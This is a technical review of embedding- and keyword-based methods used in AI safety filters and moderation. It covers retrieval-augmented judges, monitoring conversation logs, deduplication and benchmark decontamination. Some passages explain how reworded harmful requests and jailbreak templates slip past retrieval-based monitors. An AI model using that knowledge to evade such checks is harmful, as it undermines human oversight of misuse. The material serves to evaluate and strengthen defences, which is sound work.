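| GPT-4o | 4.9% → 7.3% | 88.7% → 94.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.1% → 8.2% | 86.0% → 93.6% |
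| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.5% → 23.5% | 96.5% → 97.4% |
| Mistral Large | 9.3% → 21.1% | 92.5% → 95.7% |

Every model caught more attacks with the detailed policy but also raised more false alarms, and the trade-off varied widely. Gemini's detection rate rose by 7.6 points and its false alarm rate by 1.1, while Mistral's rose by 3.2 and 11.8 points respectively.

The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the guards that scored well. They hypothesize that any reduction in missed attacks must reduce usefulness or usability. The results of changing the instructions fit that hypothesis, but one guard can still catch more attacks than another with fewer false alarms. With the short policy, GPT-4o flagged 4.9% of PHTest and caught 88.7% of the SAGE attacks, while Llama Guard flagged 5.6%, caught 81.3% and took longer to respond on PHTest and the other harmless sets.

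## Retrieving similar cases to guide a moderator or monitor

When a filter passes retrieved cases to a language model for the final decision, the model often follows the cases' labels, even though it could disregard a case that shares only words with the new text. In a 2026 study, ten models raised about twice as many false alarms when given the most similar past cases as when given typical ones. Retrieval has also brought large gains, but mostly when the stored cases and the test cases came from the same source.

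### How Class-RAG reaches a decision

Meta's Class-RAG, from October 2024, is an early and well-documented example. Its encoder, DRAGON RoBERTa, belongs to the same family as Dragon+, which favoured exact word matches in Fayyaz and colleagues' tests. The library holds 3,484 safe prompts and 3,566 unsafe ones, taken from a dataset of requests to image generators. For each concept, Chen and colleagues grouped the safe prompts into seven clusters and the unsafe prompts into another seven, then kept the most central prompt from each cluster. A large Llama model then wrote a short explanation of each prompt's label.

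The judge is a smaller Llama model that receives the two nearest safe cases and the two nearest unsafe ones. It was fine-tuned on prompts with four retrieved cases attached, and learned to give a verdict, cite the cases that supported it and explain the reasoning. To save time, the deployed judge produces only the verdict, and its probability for the word "unsafe" serves as the score. An operator can therefore see which four cases the judge received, but not which ones influenced it.

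The system always returns four cases, however distant they are from the prompt. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is a photo caption about a clock tower, with stray spaces inside the words. The system retrieves two unsafe prompts about old men and two safe ones, about a dancer and a giggling child.

### How the library changed the results

Chen and colleagues report average precision, the area under the curve of precision against recall. A perfect ranking gets 1, and random scores get roughly the harmful share of the test set. On prompts from the dataset that supplied the library, the judge and a Llama model fine-tuned without retrieval both scored 1.000. Retrieval helped a little when the researchers disguised the prompts with typos, stray spaces and similar changes. Averaged over the plain prompts and eight disguises, the score was 0.938 with retrieval and 0.908 without.

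The library mattered far more on two outside datasets, I2P++ and Unsafe Diffusion.

| Examples given to the judge | I2P++ | Unsafe Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.377 | 0.959 |
| From the original library | 0.229 | 0.917 |
| Original library plus 212 outside examples | 0.548 | 0.966 |
| Original library plus 1,691 outside examples | 0.791 | 0.985 |

The rise from 0.229 to 0.791 is the paper's main evidence that operators can adapt the system without retraining it. The top row comes from a separate experiment on the number of examples, and Chen and colleagues do not compare it with the second row. If the two are comparable, using examples from the wrong source was worse than using none. I2P++ contains 29,717 prompts, of which 4,703 are unsafe, so random scoring would get about 0.16.

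The gain on I2P++ is also easier to achieve than it looks, because all the unsafe prompts come from one collection and all the safe ones are photo captions from another. The added examples came from a separate portion of the same data, so the safe library contains captions too. The judge could do well by recognising prompts that read like captions, much as Fomin's classifiers could identify the source of a prompt.

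Chen and colleagues also replaced the encoder with WPIE, a Meta model trained on moderation data. The score on unaltered prompts from the original dataset stayed at 1.000. The average including disguised prompts fell from 0.938 to 0.912, with the largest drop on typos, from 0.877 to 0.789. This comparison mostly measures tolerance of odd spelling. It didn't include harmful requests in correctly spelled but unfamiliar words, which would better test whether an encoder finds precedents by meaning.

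In another experiment, the researchers tested how closely the judge follows its examples by reversing every label in the library and removing the explanations. The judge changed its verdict on more than 99% of the safe prompts but only 12% of the unsafe ones, a difference they attribute to Llama's safety training. A misleading unsafe precedent is therefore more likely to cause a false alarm than a misleading safe one is to let an attack through. The same asymmetry could make it hard to fix false alarms by adding safe examples.

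### Wrong neighbours and missing precedents

Shared words can bring in cases with the wrong label. One of Class-RAG's training examples concerns a surgeon whose "steady hand guides the scalpel" through delicate tissue. These are its closest unsafe and safe cases:

| Retrieved case | Label | Jaccard index with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "the surgeon's steady hand guides the scalpel, performing delicate surgery" | Unsafe | 0.50 |
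| "the surgeon's confident hand maneuvers the scalpel, conducting precise surgery" | Safe | 0.24 |

Both cases describe ordinary surgery. The training answer is "unsafe" and cites the unsafe case, so this example trains the judge to follow the closer wording when the meaning is the same. The original label was probably a mistake, and retrieval spreads such mistakes to every prompt worded like the mislabelled case.

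Drawing from both libraries gives some protection against misleading matches. If the system took the four nearest cases overall to "How do I kill a Python process?", all four could be questions about killing people. With separate draws, the judge also receives the two nearest safe cases, which may include "How do I kill a frozen program?" The comparison should make the innocent meaning clearer, if the safe library contains such a question.

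Separate draws help much less when a harmful request is worded in a new way. Suppose someone asks, "What would make a guy stop breathing for good?" The relevant precedent, "How do I kill a person?", has a Jaccard index of only 0.07 with this question. If the unsafe library also contains questions about what would make a car or a train "stop for good", each has an index of 0.70, and an encoder that responded mainly to wording would return those two instead. The closest safe case might be about making a guy stop snoring, with an index of 0.80. The rule guarantees two unsafe cases, but they may not be relevant. The judge may still recognise the danger, but without help from the retrieved cases.

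Retrieving more cases makes it more likely that the relevant precedent is among them. On I2P++, going from four examples to eight raised average precision from 0.791 to 0.839. Adding examples also makes each prompt longer, so it takes more compute to process.

### Two moderators, the same precedents

Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested whether the benefit depends on the model that receives the cases. Jev and an open-source model of the same type, Laya, each answered the same yes-or-no question with and without the five nearest labelled posts by cosine similarity. The table gives the AUROC without these posts and then with them.

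| Dataset | Jev | Laya |
|---|---|---|
| OLID (offensive tweets) | 0.789 → 0.816 | 0.800 → 0.702 |
| HateXplain (offensive posts) | 0.749 → 0.755 | 0.604 → 0.515 |
| ModerationBench (Bluesky posts) | 0.902 → 0.940 | 0.658 → 0.723 |

Precedents helped Jev on all three datasets, though barely on HateXplain. They hurt Laya on OLID and HateXplain, mainly by making it flag far more posts: its share of flagged posts rose from 34% to 74% on OLID and from 61% to 97% on HateXplain. Laya's F1 on HateXplain still rose from 57.3% to 59.3%, because flagging nearly everything catches nearly every offensive post, so a builder who looked only at F1 would have concluded that retrieval had helped.

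These tests are fairly favourable to retrieval, since every precedent came from the same dataset as the post and only exact duplicates were removed. The encoder was the same for both models, so the opposite results on OLID and HateXplain must come from how each model used the precedents.

In another experiment, the models had to choose which of Facebook's 41 hate-speech policies a sentence broke, if any. Each precedent was labeled with either the policy's name or an arbitrary code. With codes and no written rules, a model could identify the right policy only by copying the label from a similar case. Jev chose exactly the right answer 52.5% of the time with codes and 50.9% with names. Copying a label apparently works about as well as using its meaning, so the quality of the matches is very important.

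### When the nearest cases did worst

ModerationBench itself comes from Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* They labelled about 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, then gave ten models past moderation decisions as examples. There were ten examples for each of nine kinds of violation, plus ten safe posts. The examples were either random, typical (nearest to the average embedding for their label) or nearest to the post under review. On a random sample of Bluesky posts, the false positive rates were:

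| Examples | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Typical | 13.6% |
| Random | 17.2% |
| Nearest to the post | 28.7% |

Much of the increase came from posts that models wrongly called rude. There were 523 such errors with typical examples and 1,247 with the nearest ones. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that the nearest examples led several models to match superficial words or images instead of the real content. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

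Another possible explanation is that the safe examples came from verified accounts of news outlets, universities, governments and similar organisations. Even to an encoder that represents meaning well, a casual joke will probably resemble another user's rude post more than anything a university publishes. A safe library therefore has to contain harmless posts written like the ones under review. Bluesky's labels also contain errors, since human reviewers judged 16% of a sample of its moderated posts safe.

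This may also explain why nearest cases helped both models in Mazzoni and Failla's version of the benchmark. The precedents were other posts from the benchmark, labelled by human reviewers, and included safe posts by ordinary users. However, a quarter of the benchmark's posts are by organisations, and all of those are safe, so recognising an official tone would also have helped.

Gemini 3.5 Flash, a stronger judge, made fewer mistakes with the same examples, raising between 4 and 23 false alarms in each setting. But it did no better with examples than with a written policy. On the random sample, its F1 was 0.59 with typical examples and 0.60 with the policy. Retrieving new cases for every post was also slower. The open model Gemma 4 averaged 0.95 seconds per post with the written policy and 14.74 seconds with the nearest examples, many of which included images.

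Builders can also choose examples for variety. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), on detecting defamation in German, describes a version that clusters the positive and negative training examples separately and draws one at random from each cluster. The chosen examples are then less likely to all repeat the same phrase, though any one may have little to do with the new text.

### What CaseLaw embeds

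Another choice is which text to embed, which Lu and colleagues tested in CaseLaw, the Xiaohongshu system in which retrieved cases vote. A model called NoteCap first turns each post into a structured description with the suspicious passages, a summary of the main claim, the topic and the type of expression. Lu and colleagues compared embedding this description with embedding the raw post or a plain summary, using the same encoder each time. They tested on 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe posts about conflict between men and women.

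| Text given to the encoder | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Raw post | 64.6% | 31.2% |
| Summary | 72.5% | 25.5% |
| NoteCap description | 85.2% | 12.0% |

The summary probably helps by removing irrelevant wording, but the study did not measure word overlap. NoteCap also selects passages by their relevance to risk, so it does part of the moderation before retrieval.

A repeatability test gives more direct evidence of sensitivity to wording. Three general language models each described the same posts five times in NoteCap's format. The five nearest cases changed between runs for 8% to 23% of posts, depending on the model and the type of post. Because the posts were identical, the changes came from the models' descriptions, which may sometimes have differed in content as well as wording. NoteCap's descriptions always retrieved the same five cases for a given post.

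CaseLaw, which has no judge, depends heavily on the mix of cases in its library. With 40,000 cases split evenly among four risk levels, it recognised 76.6% of posts in its weakest category. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, this figure fell to 51.4%. In another test, Lu and colleagues filled three quarters of the library with cases that had near-duplicates, and the average F1 fell from 83.8% to 69.5%. A cluster of nearly identical cases can supply most of the 16 votes, so one labelling error repeated across the cluster can decide the result.

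A fine-tuned judge can adapt poorly when policy changes. Lu and colleagues revised their policy to exempt some posts that moderators had treated as risky. After the team relabelled CaseLaw's cases, its average recall fell only slightly, from 83.9% to 82.8%, while recall for their version of Class-RAG fell from 78.6% to 66.1%. The flipped-label experiment suggests a reason, since the judge there seldom followed a safe label for content it had learned to classify as unsafe.

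### TikTok's system for harmful video trends

*Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* describes a system that compares new videos with a few "seed" videos from a harmful trend. It uses similarity thresholds to decide when to act, with no language model to review the match. The encoder was trained on 430 million videos, 230 million of them with detailed labels. Training pulled together the embeddings of videos with the same type of risk and pushed apart those of videos that looked alike but had different labels.

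In a test on 25 trends, retrieval had an AUROC of 0.996, compared with 0.853 for a conventional classifier that had not seen the trends. In a manual check of 486 videos across three trends in production, retrieval found at least 95% of each trend, and the classifier found less than 3%. The paper gives no false positive rate for those three trends. In the 25-trend test, the harmless videos were a random sample, so few would have closely resembled the harmful ones.

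Training an encoder on risk labels should also work for text. On one of four moderation tasks, 83% of the top 200 results from TikTok's encoder were relevant, compared with 17% for CLIP, which was trained without risk labels. But a conventional classification network trained on labels reached 82.5% on the same task, so the labels probably matter more than the training method.

The system also tracks each seed's precision. If a seed retrieved $n$ videos over a period and $r$ of them belonged to the trend, its precision is $r/n$, and the system keeps the seed only if this is high enough. A text filter could do the same for each stored case and soon identify any that keep matching harmless prompts because of one alarming word.

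The high recall is less likely to carry over to text, because videos in a trend often reuse footage, sounds or captions, while someone making a harmful request can change every word. The closest equivalent to a trend is a templated jailbreak, and library matching also works well on those.

### Searching and clustering logs

A monitor can use the same methods to look for misuse in stored conversations with an AI system. It can search for conversations similar to a known case, or cluster all the stored conversations and have a person or a language model read a sample from each cluster.

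Majumdar and colleagues ran such a search on social media posts instead of AI conversations. They embedded 40 million Bluesky posts and looked for the nearest unmoderated neighbours of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had moderated. Human reviewers judged 34.6% of these neighbours unsafe, about 13 times the 2.7% rate among randomly chosen posts.

The experiment measured precision but not recall. If 2.7% of the 40 million posts were unsafe, the collection contained about a million violations. A search that starts from known cases is most likely to miss the violations that resemble none of them. The researchers did not measure how many words the matches shared with the original posts or compare the results with a keyword search. They note that other search methods might find different posts.

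Clustering has the same problem, but it is harder to see. Suppose ten harmful conversations use the vocabulary of chemistry homework and end up in a cluster with 10,000 harmless ones. A reviewer who reads 20 conversations from that cluster has about a 2% chance of seeing any of the ten. Reading conversations from other clusters won't help, so a monitor also needs a way to rank conversations within each cluster.

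### Replacing the encoder with keyword search

An auditor can find out how much the encoder contributes by replacing it with BM25, which uses only shared words. Its score for a stored case $x$ and a prompt $q$ is

$$\text{BM25}(q,x)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\,\frac{f(t,x)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,x)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,|x|/\overline{|x|}\right)}$$

Here $f(t,x)$ is the number of times the word $t$ occurs in the case, $|x|$ is the length of the case and $\overline{|x|}$ is the average length. $\text{IDF}(t)$ is larger for rarer words, and the constants $k_1$ and $b$ are often set near 1.2 and 0.75. With these values, a second occurrence of a word in a case of average length raises that word's contribution by only 37.5%.

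The swap needs no other changes. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) uses both cosine similarity and BM25 to choose examples for language models. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) points out another advantage of BM25, that its results depend only on the stored texts and not on an encoder's version.

The audit should use reliably labeled prompts, including harmless ones that contain alarming words and harmful ones that use new wording. The auditor runs the judge on each prompt four times.

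| Examples given to the judge | What the run measures |
|---|---|
| None | The judge's own ability |
| Random, with the usual mix of labels | The effect of having examples at all |
| Chosen by BM25 | The effect of shared words |
| Chosen by the encoder | The system as deployed |

The first comparison is between the cases that the encoder and BM25 retrieve. If they are mostly the same, the encoder adds little to a keyword search on those prompts. This overlap doesn't prove that the encoder ignores meaning, because relevant cases often share words. The prompts written in fresh words are the best place to look for a difference.

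Next, the auditor counts label disagreements among the nearest cases. For a prompt with correct label $y$ and nearest cases with labels $y_1,\dots,y_k$, the rate is

$$d=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}[y_i\neq y]$$

This count has to come from the safe and unsafe libraries combined, because a system that always draws two cases from each would get 0.5 on every prompt. If harmless prompts with alarming words have a much higher $d$ than other harmless prompts, shared words are probably bringing in the wrong cases. If $d$ is no lower with the encoder than with BM25, the encoder isn't correcting the problem.

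To check whether retrieval improves the final decisions, the auditor compares the TPR and FPR of the four runs and reads the prompts on which their verdicts differ. Suppose the encoder and BM25 versions disagree on 30 of 500 prompts, and the encoder version is right on 20 of them. If the two versions were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 10% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the encoder is better. If neither version beats the judge without examples, the operator could drop retrieval and save the computation.

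For every harmful prompt that the system misses, someone should search the library by hand for a relevant precedent. If there isn't one, the library needs more cases. If there is one but the encoder ranked it too low to be retrieved, the problem is retrieval, and BM25's rank for the same case helps show whether wording was the cause. If the judge received the right precedent and still allowed the prompt, changing the encoder won't help.

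Keyword search also sometimes finds cases that an encoder misses. *Assessing the Performance Gap Between Lexical and Semantic Models for Information Retrieval* (2025) examines legal texts for which BM25 found every cited paragraph and an encoder found none in its top five. It measures the shared wording by edit distance, number of shared short word sequences and longest common subsequence. In a safety filter, an encoder could similarly miss cases that keyword search would find through a rare drug name or a coded phrase.

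## Removing duplicates and test items from training data

Builders clean a filter's training data in two ways. Deduplication removes repeated examples, and decontamination removes examples that also appear in the test set. Both rely on measuring similarity, but deduplication typically errs by deleting distinct examples that look alike, while decontamination typically errs by missing reworded test items.

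Most of the evidence comes from web pages, programming exercises and reasoning puzzles rather than from safety filtering. In one check of web pages, more than a third of the pairs with a cosine similarity of 0.99 or higher were not duplicates. In a study of coding tests, no standard decontamination method removed more than 6.5% of the reworded items.

### How MinHash finds near-copies

MinHash estimates the Jaccard index of two texts from a short summary of each. Builders normally apply it to word sequences instead of single words, so that word order matters too. The software lists every run of, say, five consecutive words in each text. A hash function turns each run into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run, and the software keeps the smallest number for each text. The smallest numbers for texts $A$ and $B$ agree with a probability equal to the Jaccard index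 of their runs:

$$P\big(\min h(A)=\min h(B)\big)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

This works because every run in either text is equally likely to get the smallest number, and the two minimums agree only if the run with the smallest number occurs in both texts. One hash function shows only whether the minimums agree, so the software uses many. If they agree for 87 of 100 functions, the estimated index is 0.87, with a standard error of about 0.03.

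Comparing every pair would still take too long in a large dataset. A further step, locality-sensitive hashing, picks out the likely matches. For example, the software can split the 100 numbers into 20 groups of five and compare two texts only if they agree on a whole group. For texts with Jaccard index $J$, the chance of this is

$$1-(1-J^5)^{20}$$

Nearly every pair with an index of 0.87 passes this step, compared with about 5% of pairs with an index of 0.3. The software then deletes one text from each pair above a cutoff such as 0.8.

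A paraphrase rarely repeats five words in a row, so MinHash nearly always misses it. Some builders therefore add a second pass with embeddings.

### How embedding deduplication works

The second pass embeds every text, groups the embeddings into clusters of nearby vectors, and compares texts only within a cluster. The software deletes one text from any pair whose cosine similarity reaches a cutoff, often 0.95. A million texts form about 500 billion pairs, but if they fall into 1,000 equal clusters, the software needs to compare only about 500 million. However, it misses duplicates that fall in different clusters.

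In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used both passes on web text for training language models. MinHash reduced 23.3 billion documents to 8.0 billion, and the embedding pass reduced those to 6.4 billion. The embedding pass found many pages built from one template, such as salary calculators for different states, and copies of the same page saved at different times. Models trained without the embedding pass scored lower on a set of standard benchmarks.

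### Losing the example that differs by one word

A filter should allow this prompt:

> My neighbour is away until Sunday and has left me her keys, a list of phone numbers and instructions for the alarm. Write a schedule for the week that tells me when to water the plants, when to collect the post and how to feed her cat.

If "poison" replaces "feed", the filter should block it. The two versions share 40 of 46 distinct five-word runs, an index of 0.87, so MinHash with a cutoff of 0.8 would delete one of them. Changing a word in the middle of an $n$-word prompt normally alters five runs, which gives an index of

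$$\frac{n-9}{n+1}$$

Removing near-duplicates can delete a text that means the opposite of the one kept. If two texts differ only by one word in the middle, the Jaccard similarity of their five-word sequences reaches 0.8 at 49 words and 0.95 at 199. Embeddings don't reliably prevent this either. In Frias's audit, an instruction to withhold a drug and the opposite instruction had a cosine similarity of 0.96, so a cutoff of 0.95 would delete one of them.

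The order of the files may determine which of two similar documents is kept. When two documents in the same batch are too similar, CuraWeb's procedure keeps the earlier one. If a safety team used that rule on a file of attacks followed by a file of harmless prompts, it would always delete the harmless prompt in a too-similar pair.

Suppose the data has 1,000 harmful prompts containing the word "kill" and 200 harmless ones, and 150 of the harmless ones closely match a harmful prompt. Before cleaning, 83% of the prompts containing "kill" are harmful. If the software deletes those 150, the figure rises to 95%. A classifier trained on the cleaned data will treat the word as much stronger evidence of harm, because most of the harmless examples are gone.

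This argument is based on how the methods work, not on measurements of how often safety datasets lose such pairs. The closest evidence so far is Frias's test of LangChain's redundancy filter, which often dropped the contradicting document.

Deduplication is safer after labelling than before it, because the software can compare the labels of near-copies. If the labels match, it can delete one copy. If they differ, it should keep both and flag them for a person to check, since the pair may be a valuable contrast or one of the labels may be wrong.

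### How often a high cosine means a duplicate

Li and colleagues checked their embedding pass by having GPT-4o judge pairs with cosines from 0.90 to 1.00. They also replaced the single cutoff with a voting scheme. Each close neighbour adds points to a document's score, more for a higher cosine, and the software deletes the document when the score reaches ten. The table shows the share of matches that were not duplicates, first when one match is enough to delete a document and then with voting.

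| Cosine similarity | Points per match | Not duplicates, one match | Not duplicates, voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 1.00 | 8 | 37.5% | 28.0% |
| 0.98 to 0.99 | 7 | 34.8% | 21.9% |
| 0.96 to 0.98 | 6 | 42.2% | 23.1% |
| 0.95 to 0.96 | 5 | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| 0.94 to 0.95 | 4 | 65.8% | 35.5% |
| 0.92 to 0.94 | 3 | 71.6% | 34.5% |
| 0.90 to 0.92 | 2 | 85.0% | 44.4% |

Every band above 0.95 has an error rate of at least 34.8%, so a cutoff of 0.95 would be wrong about more than a third of its matches. A stricter cutoff would not help much, since the top band is slightly worse than the one below it. These rates depend on what GPT-4o counted as a duplicate, and a stricter or looser definition would change them. If the pairs came from documents already deduplicated with MinHash, the easiest duplicates were gone, which would raise the error rate among the remaining matches.

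The improvement from voting is less certain than it appears in the table. Li and colleagues present it as an empirical result, but two of the seven figures exactly match a simple calculation. A match in the 0.95 to 0.96 band counts for five points, so deletion requires two matches, and squaring the false-match rate of 0.545 gives 0.297. In the lowest band, deletion requires five matches, and 0.85 to the fifth power is 0.444. The same calculation comes within two percentage points of the other five figures, so the voting column was probably calculated by assuming that false matches are independent. They often won't be, because a document that resembles one neighbour through a shared template will resemble many others for the same reason.

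That would be a serious weakness in safety data, where hundreds of prompts may share a jailbreak template. A harmless prompt using the same template could receive ten points from attacks alone.

The scheme was also meant to protect technical documents, which naturally share a lot of vocabulary. By the paper's counts, documents about science, technology and mathematics fell from 25.1% of the data before the embedding pass to 19.5% after it. With the totals, this implies that the pass deleted about 37% of those documents and 13% of the rest. Many of the deleted technical documents may have been real duplicates, such as unit converters, but the figures don't suggest that the scheme protected specialised text. Harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes also share a specialised vocabulary.

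Li and colleagues compared four encoders and rejected jina-v3 because it gave high similarity scores to different documents that shared an opening. More than 40% of its high-similarity matches were wrong. Prompts often begin alike, for instance by giving the chatbot a role, so a safety team should test an encoder for this fault before using it to delete anything.

### Pruning examples that single words give away

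Another approach is to delete examples that are too easy rather than too similar. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) did this in *SEA-Guard* while building a guard for Southeast Asian languages from prompts that language models had written. In synthetic safety data, the style of an example often gives away its label. For example, harmless examples tend to be questions and harmful ones tend to be commands, so a classifier can learn little beyond that difference.

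The procedure starts with a deliberately crude classifier that only sees which words are present. The weight of word $v$ for label $y$ is

$$w_v=p(v,y)\,\log\frac{p(v,y)}{p(v)\,p(y)}$$

where $p(v,y)$ is the share of examples that contain the word and have the label, and $p(v)$ and $p(y)$ are the shares for the word and the label separately. Suppose half of all examples are harmful. A word that occurs in 10% of examples, nine tenths of them harmful, has a weight of 0.053 for the harmful label. A word found equally often in both classes has a weight of zero. A word that occurs in only one example per thousand has a weight of 0.0007 even if all of those are harmful, so common cues dominate.

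The software then deletes the 0.2% of examples whose correct label the crude classifier predicts most confidently, recalculates the weights, and repeats the process for up to 100 rounds. This cut the data from a million examples per language to 870,000, which would take about 70 rounds.

Pruning should affect contrasting pairs in nearly the opposite way to deduplication. If "kill" mostly appears in harmful prompts, the crude classifier will be unsure or wrong about "How do I kill a Python process?", so pruning will keep that prompt. Pruning is most likely to remove blunt attacks full of typical attack words. Losing a few does little harm, but a builder should check that enough remain.

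Training on the pruned data gave about the same accuracy as training on the full million, so the benefit was a smaller dataset. The comparison used an average score across benchmarks, which doesn't show whether the pruned version relies less on alarming words. The finished guard still raised false alarms. On English prompts about local cultures, the 8-billion-parameter version flagged 56% of the harmless ones, compared with 36% for Qwen3Guard and 10% for ShieldGemma at similar sizes.

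Tasawong and colleagues also added paraphrases of their prompts to weaken the link between particular words and labels. Semantic deduplication would remove many of those paraphrases. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) report that whether paraphrases are redundant depends partly on the model. For 1,000 educational web texts, they compared how training on the original and on an altered or translated version would change a language model's parameters. In small models, a text and its translation often changed the parameters in directions no more similar than two unrelated English texts did. In larger models, the directions were much more similar.

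This suggests that a small filter can still learn from a rewording that a large model would treat as a repeat. However, the study looked at language models trained to predict text, not classifiers.

Kazdan and colleagues also found that nearest neighbours get closer together as a dataset grows, and that this trend speeds up in very large collections. In a synthetic collection, the trend sped up at about a tenth of that size. A fixed cosine cutoff will therefore delete a larger share of a larger dataset, even if the new texts come from the same source.

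### Test items in new words

Decontamination has traditionally relied on finding strings shared by the training data and the test items. OpenAI checked for 13 consecutive words in common for GPT-3 and 50 consecutive characters for GPT-4. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed that rewording easily defeats such checks. They used a language model to rephrase test questions, then trained other models on the results. Llama 2 13B's score rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

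Yang and colleagues then compared detection methods on 100 rephrased pairs and 100 random pairs from each of three MMLU subjects. Matching ten-word sequences found none of the rephrased questions, for an F1 of 0. Their procedure partly guaranteed this result, because it kept rewriting a question until a detector such as sequence matching no longer caught it. The experiment shows that undetected rewordings can inflate a score greatly, but not that they are common.

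Sequence matching can also flag the wrong items. For example, two different algebra questions matched because both had the same four answer choices, from "True, True" to "False, True".

Embeddings did better, but not consistently. At a cutoff of 0.5, a multilingual encoder had an F1 of 0.99 on rephrased sociology questions and 0.11 on rephrased history questions. Questions within a subject already resemble each other, more in some subjects than in others. A cutoff of 0.8 might work for algebra but would miss rephrased sociology questions, while 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions. An encoder trained mainly on English failed almost completely on questions translated into Chinese.

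The method that worked on all the rephrased and translated sets used embeddings only to find candidates. It retrieved the training examples most similar to each test item, then used GPT-4 to judge whether each pair was the same question. Its F1 was between 0.94 and 0.99 on every set. In CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises written by an OpenAI model, it found rewordings of 21 of the 164 problems in the coding test HumanEval. This can happen without cheating, since a model trained on a popular test can reproduce its problems in new words.

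### Semantic duplicates in a real training set

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for naturally occurring duplicates of test items. They searched 1% of the text from the first stage of training and everything from the later stages. They counted a training example as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item, which is a broader definition than having the same meaning.

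For each test item, Spiesberger and colleagues retrieved close matches by embedding and had a language model judge them. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the harder problems from the programming site CodeForces. They then ran published decontamination methods on the confirmed pairs. The table gives the share that each method removed.

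| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 50 shared characters (GPT-4) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| 13 shared words (GPT-3) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| MinHash at 0.8, with 13-word matching | 0.1% | 0% |
| All the methods tested, combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

These rates probably understate how well string matching works on raw data, because the Olmo team had already removed the matches it found. But they are the relevant rates for a builder who downloads a "decontaminated" dataset, since they describe what remains. String matching is still worth running. At least 49.5% of the logic test ZebraLogic appeared word for word in one of Olmo 3's training sets, an error the team has since fixed.

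Cosine similarity helped find duplicates but could not reliably identify them on its own. Among the closest 0.1% of matches, the share of true duplicates was near zero at the lowest similarities and rose to between 60% and 85% above a cosine of 0.8. Deleting every match above 0.8 would therefore remove many distinct examples and leave duplicates below that threshold in place.

To find out whether these duplicates matter, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on exact or reworded copies of half of each test and measured its accuracy on the other half. For comparison, they also trained it on the closest non-duplicate texts in the data.

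| Extra training data | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 36.9% | 46.4% |
| Exact copies of the other half | 87.3% | 43.4% | 48.8% |
| Reworded copies of the other half | 86.0% to 87.9% | 28.4% to 36.8% | 53.6% |
| Near neighbours, not duplicates | 65.3% to 68.6% | 22.9% | 48.8% |

Training on reworded test problems raised accuracy on MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form, by 20 points or more, even on problems whose own rewordings were not in the training data. The gain was about seven points on MBPP, and there was none on ZebraLogic.

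Near neighbours produced no clear gain on any test, and the 2.4-point rise on MBPP is well within the margin of error. This suggests that sharing a topic is not enough to raise scores. The evidence is weaker for MuSR, because the closest text in the data had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4.

A further experiment used a more realistic amount of contamination. The researchers took half of the MuSR test problems, reworded each one four ways, and mixed the resulting 500 problems into 10,000 training examples. All three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the test than they did after clean training. Part of the difference for Olmo 3 arose because clean training lowered its accuracy, so the two Qwen models are better evidence.

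### When shared vocabulary inflates the count

Embedding matches were much less reliable in cybersecurity, where the language is closer to that of safety filters. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) checked public training sets for questions from security tests. Embeddings matched 28.0% of the 500 questions in the CyberMetric test to items in the Tülu 3 training set, but a language model confirmed matches for only 0.6% of the questions. For the Alpaca training set, the figures were 33.2% and 2.2%.

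Weerawardhena and colleagues suggest that the encoder matches texts that share security vocabulary but not content. One of their weaker matches is between a question about the security risk of using "==" to compare strings and a general question about "==" and "===" in JavaScript. They say the language model checked only a subset of the matches, so the confirmed figures may be too low, but the gap is still large.

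A word-sequence check similarly overlooked a one-word difference. It matched a test question about whether a certain crane could lift Mount Everest with a training question about the same crane and Mount Emei. The answer to both is no, so treating them as duplicates is reasonable. But if two prompts differed only in that one said "feed" and the other "poison", the same rule would treat them as duplicates even though their labels are opposite.

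### What this means for safety benchmarks

These experiments on coding, reasoning and security knowledge don't measure how much a reworded test item would raise a safety filter's score, but the detection problem is the same. Safety teams reuse well-known collections such as AdvBench and XSTest as starting points for training data, and often ask language models to write variations. If a team later tests its filter on the original collection, a string check will miss many of those variations.

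The usual remedy, removing contaminated items from the *test*, may not be enough either. On MuSR, training on rewordings of half the problems improved performance on both halves about equally. If a safety benchmark behaves the same way, a score on its "clean" items would still be too high. The builder should clean the training data, retrain, and then confirm the result with a held-out source test.

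Removing too much data also causes problems. If a team deletes every training prompt whose similarity to an XSTest prompt is above a cutoff, it will delete harmless prompts with alarming words, which the filter most needs to learn from. The filter may then do badly on XSTest because its training data lacks such prompts, and the team could wrongly blame the encoder.

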